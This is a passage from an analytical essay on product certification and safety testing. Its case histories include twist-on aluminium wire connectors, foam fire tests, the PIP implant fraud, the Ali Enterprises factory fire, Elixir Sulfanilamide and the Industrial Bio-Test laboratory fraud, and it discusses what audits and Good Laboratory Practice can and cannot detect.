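In *CPSC Staff Concerns Regarding Recently Listed Aluminum Wire Twist-On Connectors*, Stadnik (1995) sent UL's chief engineer ten objections. One was that untrained owners would attempt repairs themselves, which UL did not seem to have allowed for. CPSC's recommended repair used a crimping tool available only to trained electricians, but anyone could buy a Twister connector. Stadnik also objected that UL tested with fresh wire, although wire in houses was old and often bent or dirty, and that the tests omitted humidity and household contaminants.

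In a reply attached to King's (1995) meeting log, *Twist-On Wire Connectors for Aluminum Wire*, UL said that owners were already making bad repairs. The approved method was expensive and hard to find, so some people used connectors meant only for copper. A purpose-made connector, prefilled with a compound to keep out oxide, might be safer than what they would otherwise use. UL was willing to test with unused wire of the old type, but said that wire pulled from buildings varied too much to give repeatable results.

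A repeatable test lets a certifier treat all manufacturers alike, but the variation that UL wanted to exclude would occur in people's houses.

They also disagreed about whether an accelerated test could show how connectors would perform over time. UL ran a high current through each connector, repeatedly heating and cooling it, and considered this a good way to tell sound connections from bad ones. Jesse Aronstein, a consulting engineer who had tested such connectors for years, told the meeting that the method did not reproduce the stresses of ordinary use. In his earlier tests for CPSC, some UL-listed connectors had become red hot at about 17 amps on a circuit rated for 20. A Canadian connector had passed essentially the same kind of test as UL's and then done badly in long trials at normal currents.

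UL answered that the failures involved older or unlisted products, and that past studies had been impossible to duplicate. It wrote that "UL normally does not conduct chronic studies" and reserved them for products with a known long-term problem, because otherwise new products would take years to reach the market. Ideal had not extensively tested the connector in conditions for which it was not intended, such as high humidity, and attributed nearly all failed connections to people who ignored instructions or badly misapplied the product.

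UL had a fair point about delay, but it applied poorly to twist-on connectors for aluminium, because this type of product already had a long-term problem. In its 2011 booklet, the CPSC still accepts them only as a temporary, emergency repair and reports that substantial numbers overheated severely in tests. The booklet gives no separate results for the Twister, so it does not show whether that model was better than its predecessors.

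### Foam plastics and the tunnel test

Electrical connections failed in conditions that a laboratory had not reproduced. Foam insulation did undergo a fire test, but the test poorly simulated a real fire involving that material.

In the Steiner tunnel test, a technician fixes a sample to the ceiling of a 25-foot chamber, applies a strong flame at one end for ten minutes, and watches how far the fire travels. The result is a flame-spread index, on which a lower number is better. The test suits boards that stay in place while they burn. Some foams, such as polystyrene, melt and fall away from the flame, so a material that burns fiercely in a room can get a low number.

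According to Green Science Policy Institute's *Healthier Insulation*, building codes have applied the test to foam insulation since 1961. A low rating reassured builders and buyers, and some left the foam exposed on walls and ceilings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, then intervened. In August 1973, Materials Engineering's *FTC Says Plastics Are a Serious Fire Hazard* (1973) reported its warning to engineers. The industry settled the next year, and Building Official and Code Administrator's *Plastics Industry Makes Peace With FTC* (1974) reported that the consent orders, which are binding settlements, called for alerting users to the hazard.

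Codes now generally require builders to cover foam with a thermal barrier such as plasterboard, and they still require the tunnel test. Interface (2013), a trade journal for roofing and building consultants, gives the usual limit as a flame-spread index of 75. Manufacturers add flame retardants to help their foam meet it.

A 2012 study by Babrauskas and colleagues, which Interface set out to rebut, argued for dropping the test. It found that the foam's rating makes little difference to a fire when plasterboard covers the foam, and that uncovered foam is unacceptably dangerous with or without retardants. The Green Science Policy Institute, a campaigning body that helped write the study, adds that the retardants may harm health. The American Public Health Association's *Reducing Flame Retardants in Building Insulation to Protect Public Health* (2016) identifies manufacture, installation and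 disposal as the main sources of exposure, and notes that Sweden and Norway have changed their codes to allow foam without retardants.

Interface defends the test partly by pointing to misuse and accidents. Foam lies uncovered on building sites, electrical faults can start fires inside finished walls, and a builder might use untreated foam meant for houses in a commercial building that requires treated foam. It also objects that most of the research cited by Babrauskas and colleagues concerned polystyrene, which behaves differently from other foams. The possibility of misuse and accidents is a reasonable argument for testing foam in those situations, but a weaker one for relying on a tunnel test that may misjudge how foam burns in them. Once a code sets a numerical limit, manufacturers design products to meet it, and the test can continue to shape those products long after engineers have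 found faults in the test.

### The FTC's attempt to regulate certifiers

In December 1978 the FTC proposed a rule on certification. Rawie reports that it would have required every certifier to tell buyers which standard its seal was based on and what that standard's limitations were. If a certifier was effectively the only choice in its market and a government relied on it, it would also have needed written procedures and an appeals process, and could not have refused certification on irrelevant grounds.

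FTC staff gave the example of lighted Christmas ornaments. Buyers may have thought a trade association's standard meant the ornaments were safe, but it covered only the electrical wiring, and parts of the ornaments turned out to be highly flammable. Staff also cited UL's certification of aluminium wire as a case where the underlying standard was inadequate. UL called that account unsupported hearsay and replied that properly installed aluminium wire posed no unreasonable hazard.

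"Properly installed" is an important condition, and the proposed rule might have made certifiers print such conditions next to the seal. This would have shown buyers the limits of the evidence, though it would not have revealed uses nobody had thought of. Rawie asked whether buyers and officials would pay attention to the printed conditions, but had no data to answer the question.

*The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) recounts how industries that the FTC had been investigating pressed Congress to limit its powers. In section 7 of the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, Congress barred the FTC from using its main consumer-protection power, over unfair or deceptive practices, to make rules on standards and certification. The FTC kept its power to make rules against unfair competition and could still pursue individual cases of deception.

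By then the FTC had taken evidence from 200 witnesses and received 1,200 written comments, in a record of about 90,000 pages. *Procedures for Standards and Certification Rulemaking* (Schroeder, 1981) circulated the FTC's decision to continue on competition grounds alone. A duty to disclose a standard's limitations is hard to justify on those grounds, since it mainly protects buyers from being misled. The FTC never issued the rule, and the restriction remains in the U.S. Code.

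### Turkey fryers and the refusal to certify

A certifier that expects serious misuse can also refuse to certify a product. An outdoor turkey fryer is a tall pot of hot oil on a gas burner. Some cooks overfill the pot or lower in a half-frozen bird, and the oil boils over onto the flame. Others set the fryer on a wooden deck, where it can tip. After fires and burns, UL tested fryers and decided not to certify any of them because it thought people were too likely to use them dangerously.

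CSA International, a competing certifier, did the opposite and advised buyers to choose a certified model. People were going to fry turkeys anyway, and a fryer that had passed some tests was presumably better than one that had passed none. UL had defended the Twister with much the same argument.

By refusing to certify turkey fryers, UL avoided reassuring people about a product it considered dangerous. But fryers stayed on the market, and UL gave up the chance to make manufacturers improve them in return for its mark. CSA kept that influence by certifying fryers, but risked suggesting that a certified fryer was safe even when used carelessly. The better policy depends on how much certified designs reduce injuries and how many more people buy fryers because of the mark. Comparing injury rates between certified and uncertified models would help, but it would not account for people who chose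 not to fry a turkey because of UL's refusal.

### Hoverboards and e-bikes

Hoverboards, the self-balancing scooters that became popular in 2015, went on sale before there was a safety standard for the whole device. A charger or another component might carry a certification mark, but buyers could learn little from it about how the battery, charger and motor would behave together. Riders charged the boards indoors and handled them roughly, and some boards caught fire. In 2016 UL introduced UL 2272, which covers the complete electrical system, and CPSC told sellers it expected hoverboards to meet the standard.

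UL 2849 covers an electric bicycle's motor, battery and charger as a system, but most places did not require manufacturers to follow it. In New York City, delivery workers who rode all day often charged their bikes overnight in apartments and hallways, sometimes with a replacement battery or a charger made for another model. After a series of fatal fires, the city passed a law in 2023 that required certification for e-bikes and similar devices sold there.

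The law made the standard mandatory, at least for new sales, but certification still could not cover every use. A laboratory tests an e-bike with a particular battery and charger, so the results no longer apply if the owner later buys a cheaper battery. Owners of uncertified bikes could also keep charging them.

### The cost of learning from injuries

In most of these cases, people were hurt, someone outside the laboratory compiled the reports, the certifier changed its test, and manufacturers then changed their designs. The foam case got only partway, because the industry added chemicals and the test did not change. With turkey fryers, UL went no further than refusing to certify them.

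Two delays determine the cost. Suppose a misuse causes d deaths a year, the certifier takes T years to require a safer design, and the old units last up to L years and leave use at a steady rate. If sales are stable and the new design works perfectly, the total number of deaths after the first reports is about

d × (T + L/2).

With ten deaths a year, a five-year delay in correcting the test and a product that lasts eight years, the total is 90 deaths. If the product lasts sixty years, as house wiring may, the total is 350, and 300 of those deaths come after the certifier has corrected its test. Revising the test quickly is therefore the most useful step for a hair dryer. For wiring, it matters far more to find and repair what is already in the walls, which a certifier usually has no power to order.

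The formula also measures time from the first reports. An electrocution in a bath is reported immediately and its cause is recognisable, whereas an electrical connection may take years to fail and the resulting fire may destroy the evidence.

All these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often certifiers succeed. If one laboratory catches 95 of 100 dangerous misuses before sale and another catches 5 of 10, each misses five, and a collection of case histories would make them look equally good. Rawie recommended studying certification programmes that had stayed out of controversy, and comparing the number of known problems with the number of products certified. Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, took a step in this direction by pairing public and private standards for similar hazards, including those of woodstoves and grain elevators,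 and questioned the common belief that private standards are too lenient.

Pairing makes the comparison fairer but does not supply the missing count. The best evidence would be certifiers' confidential records of prototypes that failed a misuse test and went back to the maker for redesign.

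## Case histories from certified factories and medical devices

In the electrical and fire cases, a laboratory had at least tested the product. Many certificates, including those for management systems, are based mainly on an audit of procedures and records. An auditor can easily spot a missing record but will miss a false one unless somebody compares it with what it describes.

### Breast implants and the wrong silicone

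In Europe, private certifiers called notified bodies assess the riskier medical devices before they go on sale. National governments appoint them, and a manufacturer may hire any one in the EU. *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012), a report by Afssaps, France's health products agency at the time, describes the procedure for devices in the highest risk class, which has included breast implants since 2003. The notified body reviews the device's design file and audits the manufacturer's quality system on site. It then issues two certificates that let the manufacturer put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. Auditors usually return once a year.

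This arrangement relies on the manufacturer to disclose changes, such as a new raw material, before making them. The auditors sent their reports to the manufacturer, and the rules of the time required the notified body to pass them to the national authority only if the authority asked.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which Jean-Claude Mas founded in France in 1991, chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. As the law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* notes, TÜV certified PIP's quality system and its design file. The file named one silicone gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with a different, industrial-grade gel.

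TÜV's auditors saw the design file, the batch records and the production instructions. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* describes this paperwork as complete and adds that PIP systematically concealed every sign of the other gel. The EU's Court of Justice recorded in a 2017 judgment that TÜV made eight visits between November 1998 and November 2008, all announced in advance. In those ten years TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The notice gave PIP time before each visit to hide any containers and invoices that would have revealed the other gel.

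French inspectors had visited in June 2001, soon after PIP began selling silicone implants in France. They found many discrepancies but accepted PIP's answers, and the samples they took passed testing. They did not return for almost nine years. Afssaps' *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2012) states that in that period the agency followed PIP only through reports of harm to patients, and that TÜV did not forward its annual audit reports.

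Reports of harm gave little warning about PIP silicone implants, whose reported rupture rate looked much like competitors' until 2009. Health professionals reported 10 ruptures from 2000 to 2003, 13 from 2004 to 2006, and 6 in 2007. The manufacturer supplied most of the reports for 2004 to 2006. Professionals then reported 21 ruptures in 2008 and 29 in 2009. Afssaps analysed the 2008 reports only in mid-2009, when it had the sales figures needed to calculate a rate.

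One surgeon wrote to Afssaps repeatedly and got no reply. A rising number of reports, the surgeon's warnings and a tip-off led the agency to summon PIP at the end of 2009. Some of the company's answers were inconsistent, so Afssaps sent inspectors on 16 March 2010. They found the fraud within three days, and on 29 March the agency suspended sales and use of the implants. Over the next 21 months it received 11 times as many reports about PIP implants as in the previous nine years. Many concerned ruptures from 2008 and 2009 that doctors had not reported at the time.

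More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). Medical Xpress' *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal* (2013) put the rupture risk at twice that of rival brands and reported that 16,426 women had their implants removed. French cancer experts found no evidence of a higher cancer risk than with other implants. But the gel irritated tissue in rabbits and varied in quality from batch to batch, and Afssaps considered this reason enough to offer removal.

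PIP seems to have been an exception among implant makers. French inspectors also visited the other manufacturers between 2010 and 2013 and tested samples of their implants and gel. ANSM (2014), the successor to Afssaps, reported no faults that would put patients at risk.

### Announced and unannounced visits

Afssaps was not sure that unannounced inspections would have exposed the fraud, because it was so elaborate. The inspectors of March 2010 already suspected something, whereas an auditor who arrived unannounced but read only the batch records might have left satisfied.

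Afssaps proposed combining surprise visits with a comparison of raw materials bought and products made. Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory sells 20,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, so it needs 6,000 kilograms. If it bought only 1,500 kilograms of the declared gel, three-quarters of the implants must contain something else. An auditor can discover this without finding the substitute or knowing what it is. PIP could have forged invoices as well, but an auditor could then have asked the gel's supplier how much it had sold. Afssaps also suggested checking what the manufacturer paid, since an unusually low price can be a sign of poorer material.

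The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) advised notified bodies to make unannounced visits. The trade publication MedTech Intelligence gives the minimum as one visit every three years, by two auditors for at least a day, with more frequent visits for high-risk devices. The manufacturer pays for the visits. Almost all notified bodies began them in 2014, and *Unannounced Audit*, a notice from the notified body BSI, extended them to critical subcontractors and suppliers where appropriate.

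The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, made surprise audits compulsory at least once every five years. During each audit, the notified body must test a sample of devices or of the production process. For the highest risk class, surveillance must also include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities bought match the quantities in the finished devices. Afssaps had asked for almost exactly this. The European Commission had tested its planned law against the PIP case before proposing it.

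How much the frequency matters depends on how good each visit is. PIP sold silicone implants for about nine years. If a surprise visit had a 30% chance of exposing such a fraud, three visits would have exposed it with a probability of

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66,

or 66%. One visit in nine years, which the five-year minimum would allow, gives 30%. If the quantity check raised the chance per visit to 80%, even a single visit would do better than three of the weaker kind.

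### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. The News International's *Baldia factory fire victims movement for safety of workers goes on* describes hundreds of workers locked inside. Twenty-two days before the fire, the factory had been certified to SA8000, a labour standard that includes health and safety.

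Five organisations stood between the factory floor and the shops that sold its clothes:

- **Social Accountability International (SAI)** owned the SA8000 standard.
- **Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS)**, which SAI had set up, accredited the certifiers.
- **RINA**, an Italian certifier, issued the certificate.
- **RI&CA**, a subcontractor, carried out the audits in Pakistan in June and July 2012.
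- **KiK**, a German discount retailer, was the factory's main customer.

Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group that has campaigned against the auditors, says in its *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* that RINA never visited the factory and that SAAS had not accredited RI&CA. SAAS had therefore checked the competence of RINA, which signed the certificate, but not that of RI&CA, which inspected the factory. RINA did have an office in Karachi and had certified 100 companies in Pakistan, according to The Express Tribune.

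The workers knew the building best, but little of what they knew seems to have reached the auditors. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only when auditors came. The activist outlet Liberation News reported that an SAI spokesperson acknowledged managers had known of the inspection in advance. Survivors said managers had coached them to lie and threatened to dismiss anyone who mentioned unsafe conditions.

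Each later step removed more detail. The subcontractor wrote a report on what it saw, RINA reduced the report to a decision to certify the factory, and KiK received that decision. Anyone further along who doubted the result would have had to go back to the factory, which the certificate was meant to make unnecessary.

KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) gives the customer's view of the certification. It says that a third party had already audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings remained. The factory then received the SA8000 certificate, which KiK calls "ambitious", and KiK says it placed its orders in good faith. Repeated audits can improve a building if the factory fixes what the auditor finds. They also teach managers what the auditor looks at, so a factory could put up extinguishers just for the day of the audit.

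In September 2020 a Karachi court treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death and four gatekeepers to life in prison. Clean Clothes Campaign reported the sentences in *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* (2020) and objected that the verdict ignored the industry's failures. No auditor could have been expected to foresee an arson attack, but working exits protect people whatever starts a fire. An audit that checks safeguards of this kind can therefore reduce the harm from unforeseen causes, provided the factory keeps them in place.

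### Whether certified organisations do better

Two disasters cannot show how certified organisations perform on average. *The Future in Focus*, by LRQA, a large certifier, concedes that a certificate for safety management does not require any particular level of safety.

Researchers who compare certified firms with others face an obvious objection, which is that better-run firms may be more likely to apply. Suppose certified sites go from 8 injuries per 1,000 workers to 6, while similar uncertified sites go from 10 to 9. The certified sites end up 3 injuries better, but they started 2 better. Certification can claim only the difference between the two gaps:

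(9 − 6) − (10 − 8) = 1.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. To make that assumption more plausible, researchers match each certified site with uncertified sites that looked about equally likely to apply.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to study the effects of ISO 9001, the quality-management standard. Companies that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business than their matches. Among the survivors, adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. The standard is about consistent quality, so a transformation in workplace safety would have been surprising.

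In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard that preceded ISO 45001. They linked certifiers' confidential records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data for individual workplaces. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. Using matching and difference-in-differences, they estimated that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20%.

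A Danish study of the same standard found no such improvement after certification. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 others. Severe accidents were already 14% less common at the certified workplaces two years before certification, and 15% less common three years after it.

The two results may be compatible. Workplaces may become safer while they prepare for their first audit, and a study that begins measuring at certification would miss that improvement. Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their data cannot distinguish it from self-selection.

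Whether certification makes firms safer or attracts firms that are already safer hardly matters to a buyer choosing between suppliers, because the certificate helps to identify safer firms either way. It matters a great deal to a government that wants to make certification compulsory. Once every firm has to hold the certificate, it no longer separates the careful firms from the rest, and the only benefit left is the improvement that certification itself produces.

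Evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is more mixed, and the firms that seek certification are not always the better ones. *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* (Blackman, 2011) examined 80,611 Mexican businesses, of which 298 were certified. A fine from the environmental regulator roughly doubled a plant's chance of becoming certified over the next three years, perhaps because fined plants wanted to look better. After certification, plants received about 0.023 fines a year each, almost the same as matched uncertified plants. Fines were so rare that the study could rule out only a reduction of more than 42% of the certified plants' rate.

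In the United States, by contrast, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash) found that joining ISO 14001 improved legal compliance in a sample of about 3,700 facilities. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* (Zobel, 2016) compared 66 Swedish firms that had the system with 50 that did not over 12 years, and found no significant difference after accounting for their earlier efforts. Blackman also cites American research by King and colleagues in which adopting an environmental management system reduced toxic emissions, but certifying it reduced them no further. If that holds more widely, the benefit comes from the work inside the firm, and the certifier's visit mostly documents it.

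*Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025), a newer study, covers 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022. It estimates that a company with all its sites certified uses about 16% less energy per unit of output in the short run than if it had none certified. The model assumes that most of each year's change carries over into the next, so its coefficients imply an eventual reduction of more than 99%. That is not credible, so the short-run figure deserves some caution too.

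All these studies measure average results on hazards that the standards already cover. Certified sites can average 20% fewer injuries and still have an occasional catastrophe. None of the studies tests whether certified firms are quicker to notice when customers use their products in new and dangerous ways, which is the most interesting question for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI.

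### An audit is a sample, and fraud is out of scope

In both cases, the certifiers make versions of the argument that an audit samples conditions on a particular day and is meant to check a client's system, not to investigate a crime. TÜV Rheinland says it was one of PIP's victims, and a French criminal court partly supported this by convicting Mas of defrauding it and sentencing him to four years in prison. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* adds that the company suspended PIP's certificates as soon as the fraud was discovered. RINA maintains that Ali Enterprises complied with SA8000 at the time of the audit and that photographs taken after the fire show substantially different conditions.

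The point about sampling is sound if the auditor chooses the sample. If a factory locks its exits on 90 days out of 100, a visit on a random day has a 90% chance of finding them locked. If the factory knows the date, the chance may be close to zero, because it can unlock them for the visit. RINA's reply may therefore be accurate about the day of the audit but of little use to a worker on other days. The reply is less persuasive for features that nobody can change overnight, such as the number of staircases.

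Detecting fraud is partly an auditor's job. A certifier cannot reasonably be expected to catch every forger, but PIP's paperwork was mainly supposed to establish which gel went into the implants. If nobody checks the documents against the product, the certificate is reliable only for manufacturers who were already honest. An auditor could have compared gel purchases with sales using ordinary accounting, without a criminal investigation.

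PIP was mainly a case of a manufacturer deceiving its certifier. Surprise visits, product samples and quantity checks directly address that problem, as do confidential interviews away from managers when the evidence is what workers know. Patients may also have assumed that somebody regularly tested the implants, although TÜV had certified a design file and a quality system. More honest records at PIP would not have corrected that assumption.

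At Ali Enterprises, managers staged the audit, if the workers' accounts are right, and KiK took a finding about a few days in June and July as an assurance that fire protection was in place in September. KiK was right that SA8000 covers safety at work, but it relied on the finding for too long. According to RINA, SAAS significantly revised the standard after the fire, especially on fire safety. Stricter requirements help only if somebody checks them on an ordinary working day, and they don't show a buyer how old the evidence is. A certificate could do that at little cost by listing the dates of the visits, whether the factory had notice of them, and which firm sent the auditors.

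## Case histories from drug testing laboratories

The audit of the Karachi factory went to a retailer that could do little to check it. Drug makers, by contrast, send their laboratory results to a regulator whose scientists can demand the underlying records. The United States built this system over four decades, usually after deaths or a fraud exposed gaps in the existing checks.

### A new solvent for an old drug

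By 1937 doctors had for some time been safely using sulfanilamide tablets and powder to treat streptococcal infections. That June a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted the drug as a liquid. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's control laboratory checked the mixture's appearance, flavour and fragrance and found them satisfactory. Massengill then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" without testing it on animals.

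Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. In September and October more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

Massengill seems to have assumed that sulfanilamide's good record would apply to any form of the drug. But patients also swallowed the solvent, which was new. A duty to report changes, like the one in ISO/IEC 17065, would not have helped if the firm thought this change was unimportant.

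The firm's owner said it could not have foreseen the results. That is hard to accept, because medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have confirmed it. The patients also took the medicine for its intended use, which is the one use a maker can always test.

On 11 October, about five weeks after the first shipments, physicians in Tulsa reported the deaths to the American Medical Association (AMA), the main US doctors' organisation. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison, and the FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the rest. They recovered all of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed except for 47 pints, which had caused all the deaths.

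Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the elixir only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to recover it.

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. Before selling a new drug, a company now had to send the FDA evidence that the drug was safe when people used it as the label directed, so the law tied approval to intended use from the start. The company could go ahead if the agency did not object within a set period, at first 60 days. A familiar ingredient in an unfamiliar preparation could count as a new drug. Until 1962 a company did not have to prove that its drug worked.

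### The American Medical Association's seal

The laboratory that identified the poison belonged to the American Medical Association (AMA), which had been certifying drugs for years. The AMA had set up its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905. Fishbein, the long-time editor of the AMA's journal, writes in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* that the Council's main purpose at first was to advise the editor on advertisements for proprietary medicines, so that the journal would carry only products of known composition and established merit. Later the AMA also awarded a seal of acceptance. The Council had not accepted Massengill's elixir, but the company did not have to apply.

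Control over advertising gave the Council influence that no law had given it, because the journal reached the doctors who wrote prescriptions. But each time the Council rejected a product, the AMA lost an advertiser. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, which is critical of Fishbein, reports that drug advertising covered a growing share of the association's operating expenses after 1924. The AMA's Committee on Foods, which awarded a similar seal, required makers of infant formula to advertise only to the medical profession. For many years formula was among the most advertised products in the journal.

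In 1955 the AMA ended the seal programme, and drug makers no longer needed the Council's acceptance to advertise in the journal. The association's advertising income roughly tripled between 1950 and 1960. Senator Estes Kefauver, whose subcommittee investigated the drug industry from 1959, pressed the AMA on the link between the two changes. Several historians have concluded that it gave up the programme partly to attract advertisers.

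The timing supports them but does not settle the matter. Drug companies had many more products to advertise in the 1950s, including new antibiotics and tranquillisers, so the AMA's income would probably have risen anyway. Reviewing all those products would also have become more expensive, and the FDA was already judging safety. A comparison with medical journals that had never required a seal would help separate the effect of the AMA's decision from the general boom. The motive matters less for doctors than the seven-year gap that followed, when a company could advertise a new drug in the country's leading medical journal although neither the Council nor the law required proof that it worked.

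### Industrial Bio-Test

The 1938 Act, and later the pesticide laws, created a large demand for animal studies. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), which Joseph Calandra founded near Chicago in 1953, grew by meeting that demand. Schneider reported in *Faking It*, a 1983 magazine investigation, that IBT had performed about 22,000 toxicology studies and, by one estimate, did 35% to 40% of all such tests in the country.

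Schneider drew on grand jury testimony from IBT's technicians. In one room, which they called the Swamp, a faulty watering system sprayed the cages continuously. Mice drowned in their feeding troughs and rats died of exposure. In one two-year study there, 80% of the animals died.

The technicians also described how IBT turned such studies into respectable reports. In 1971 it began testing two farm chemicals on mice for a company called Chemagro. The plan was to feed the mice the chemicals for 18 months and give a control group a known carcinogen, to show that these mice could develop cancer. So many mice died that a manager ordered 1,000 replacements and told the technician to leave them out of the records. IBT killed the animals after 14 months without telling Chemagro. Too few of the control mice had survived to be useful, so another manager took the results from a different company's study.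 The mice in that study had a carcinogen painted on their skin, and IBT recalculated the dose as if they had eaten it.

A Canadian regulator became suspicious and asked for the raw list of deaths. Philip Smith, the young technician who had written the report, testified that IBT told him to treat the false mortality table as "gospel". He then spent more than half his working time over four or five months inventing individual records that added up to it. The regulator accepted them. It was right to ask for the raw records, but they came by post from the people who had written the report, so it could check only whether the numbers agreed with one another.

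The fraud came to light through naproxen, an arthritis drug. IBT had ended a long rat study of the drug after 22 months and did not tell its maker, Syntex, until 1976. Smith had searched the laboratory for the blood and urine results and found none from after the fifteenth month. FDA staff noticed inconsistencies in the study and went to examine the original records. A U.S. Senate hearing record lists an FDA memo on an inspection of IBT from 11 to 16 April 1976, along with reviews of the raw naproxen data.

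Regulators then had to determine how many of IBT's studies they could still use. By a commonly cited count, 618 of 867 audited studies (71%) were invalid. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an advocacy article, cites higher figures of over 80%, and later over 90%, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides. The share depends partly on what "invalid" means. A summary of the EPA's review shows that the term covered studies the manufacturer had chosen not to audit. Some of those may have been sound, though a company that believed in its study had good reason to check it. In 1982 the EPA also removed short-term studies from the review, so none of these percentages describes all 22,000 studies.

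On 21 October 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT officials, including the two managers from the Chemagro study. The Christian Science Monitor's *3 former officials found guilty in lab fraud case* reported that all three were guilty of mail fraud and two of making false statements to the government. It added that later tests by other laboratories had found the products in the case safe. But faked studies leave a product's safety unknown, and not all the products IBT had tested turned out to be harmless. Schneider notes that the EPA had by then cancelled most uses of toxaphene and DBCP, two insecticides that makers had registered with extensive IBT data.

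It is less clear how far the clients were to blame. A Justice Department investigator told Schneider that "companies knew this was the place to get the results they wanted". One of the convicted managers, Paul Wright, had come from Monsanto, supervised IBT's tests of a Monsanto antibacterial agent, and then returned to Monsanto. In 1975, when an IBT draft described one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals as "slightly tumorigenic", Monsanto asked IBT to change the wording to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and Calandra agreed. But IBT also hid from Chemagro and Syntex that tests had ended early, and it had taken on far more work than it could do, so a rule against client pressure would have dealt with only part of the problem.

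### Good Laboratory Practice, part by part

The FDA issued its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules in December 1978, and they took effect the following June. The EPA announced its own rules eleven days after the IBT verdicts (EPA, 1983). The rules cover safety tests on animals, cells and other laboratory systems, but not studies on people. The University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* reproduces the FDA's text, and the case of the Chemagro mice illustrates what each part is for.

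Under GLP, the laboratory's management must name a study director before the study begins. This scientist is the "single point of study control" and is responsible for the conduct of the study, the records and the report. The director must approve changes to the written plan and ensure that staff record unexpected reactions and anything else that might affect the results. At IBT, one manager supplied the mortality table, another replaced the control group, and a junior technician wrote up the study. A study director could not have shifted responsibility to others in this way.

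The laboratory also needs a quality assurance unit, whose members may not work on the studies they check. The unit keeps a master schedule of every study, with its sponsor, starting date and current status, so there should be a record of any study that the laboratory abandons or cuts short. The unit inspects each study while it is running, looks for unauthorised departures from the plan, and compares the final report with the raw data. These checks would have given an honest unit several chances to notice 1,000 extra mice. The unit then signs a statement of its inspection dates, which is included in the report.

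The FDA defines raw data as the original worksheets, notes and instrument records needed to reconstruct a study. Smith's list of deaths would not qualify, because nobody had observed the deaths. The laboratory must move raw data and specimens to an archive with restricted access by the time the study closes. German laboratories must keep the archive for 15 years, according to *35 Years of GLP in Germany* (Schmidtsdorff and Strüh, 2026).

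Finally, the laboratory has to let FDA inspectors in to examine and copy its records. If it refuses, the FDA will not consider the study in support of an application. The company may still have to submit the results, so it cannot count on hiding a bad study by having the laboratory refuse inspection. Inspectors may see when the quality unit inspected a study and by what procedures, but they have no general right to read what it found. This exemption presumably encourages the unit to write frankly, but it also hides from the FDA problems that the laboratory already knows about.

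FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice (Nonclinical Laboratories)* (2025) tells inspectors to visit laboratories about every two years, and to arrive at commercial ones unannounced unless instructed otherwise. Inspectors choose completed studies to audit and, if possible, accompany staff to retrieve the data from the archive. These surprise visits are more frequent than the minimum Europe set for device makers after the PIP fraud. German laboratories apply for their own inspections, which come about three years apart.

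Schmidtsdorff and Strüh count 45 countries that accept one another's GLP data, which spares companies from repeating animal tests for each market. However, a false study accepted in one country can then be used in the others.

### What accurate records cannot show

Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics that can act like the hormone oestrogen, prompted a dispute about what Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) proves. The FDA and its European counterpart for food had judged BPA safe at ordinary exposures, relying mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies and giving little weight to hundreds of academic ones. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) objected in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* that GLP governs record-keeping but sets no standard for the quality of a study's design or for whether its methods are sensitive or up to date.

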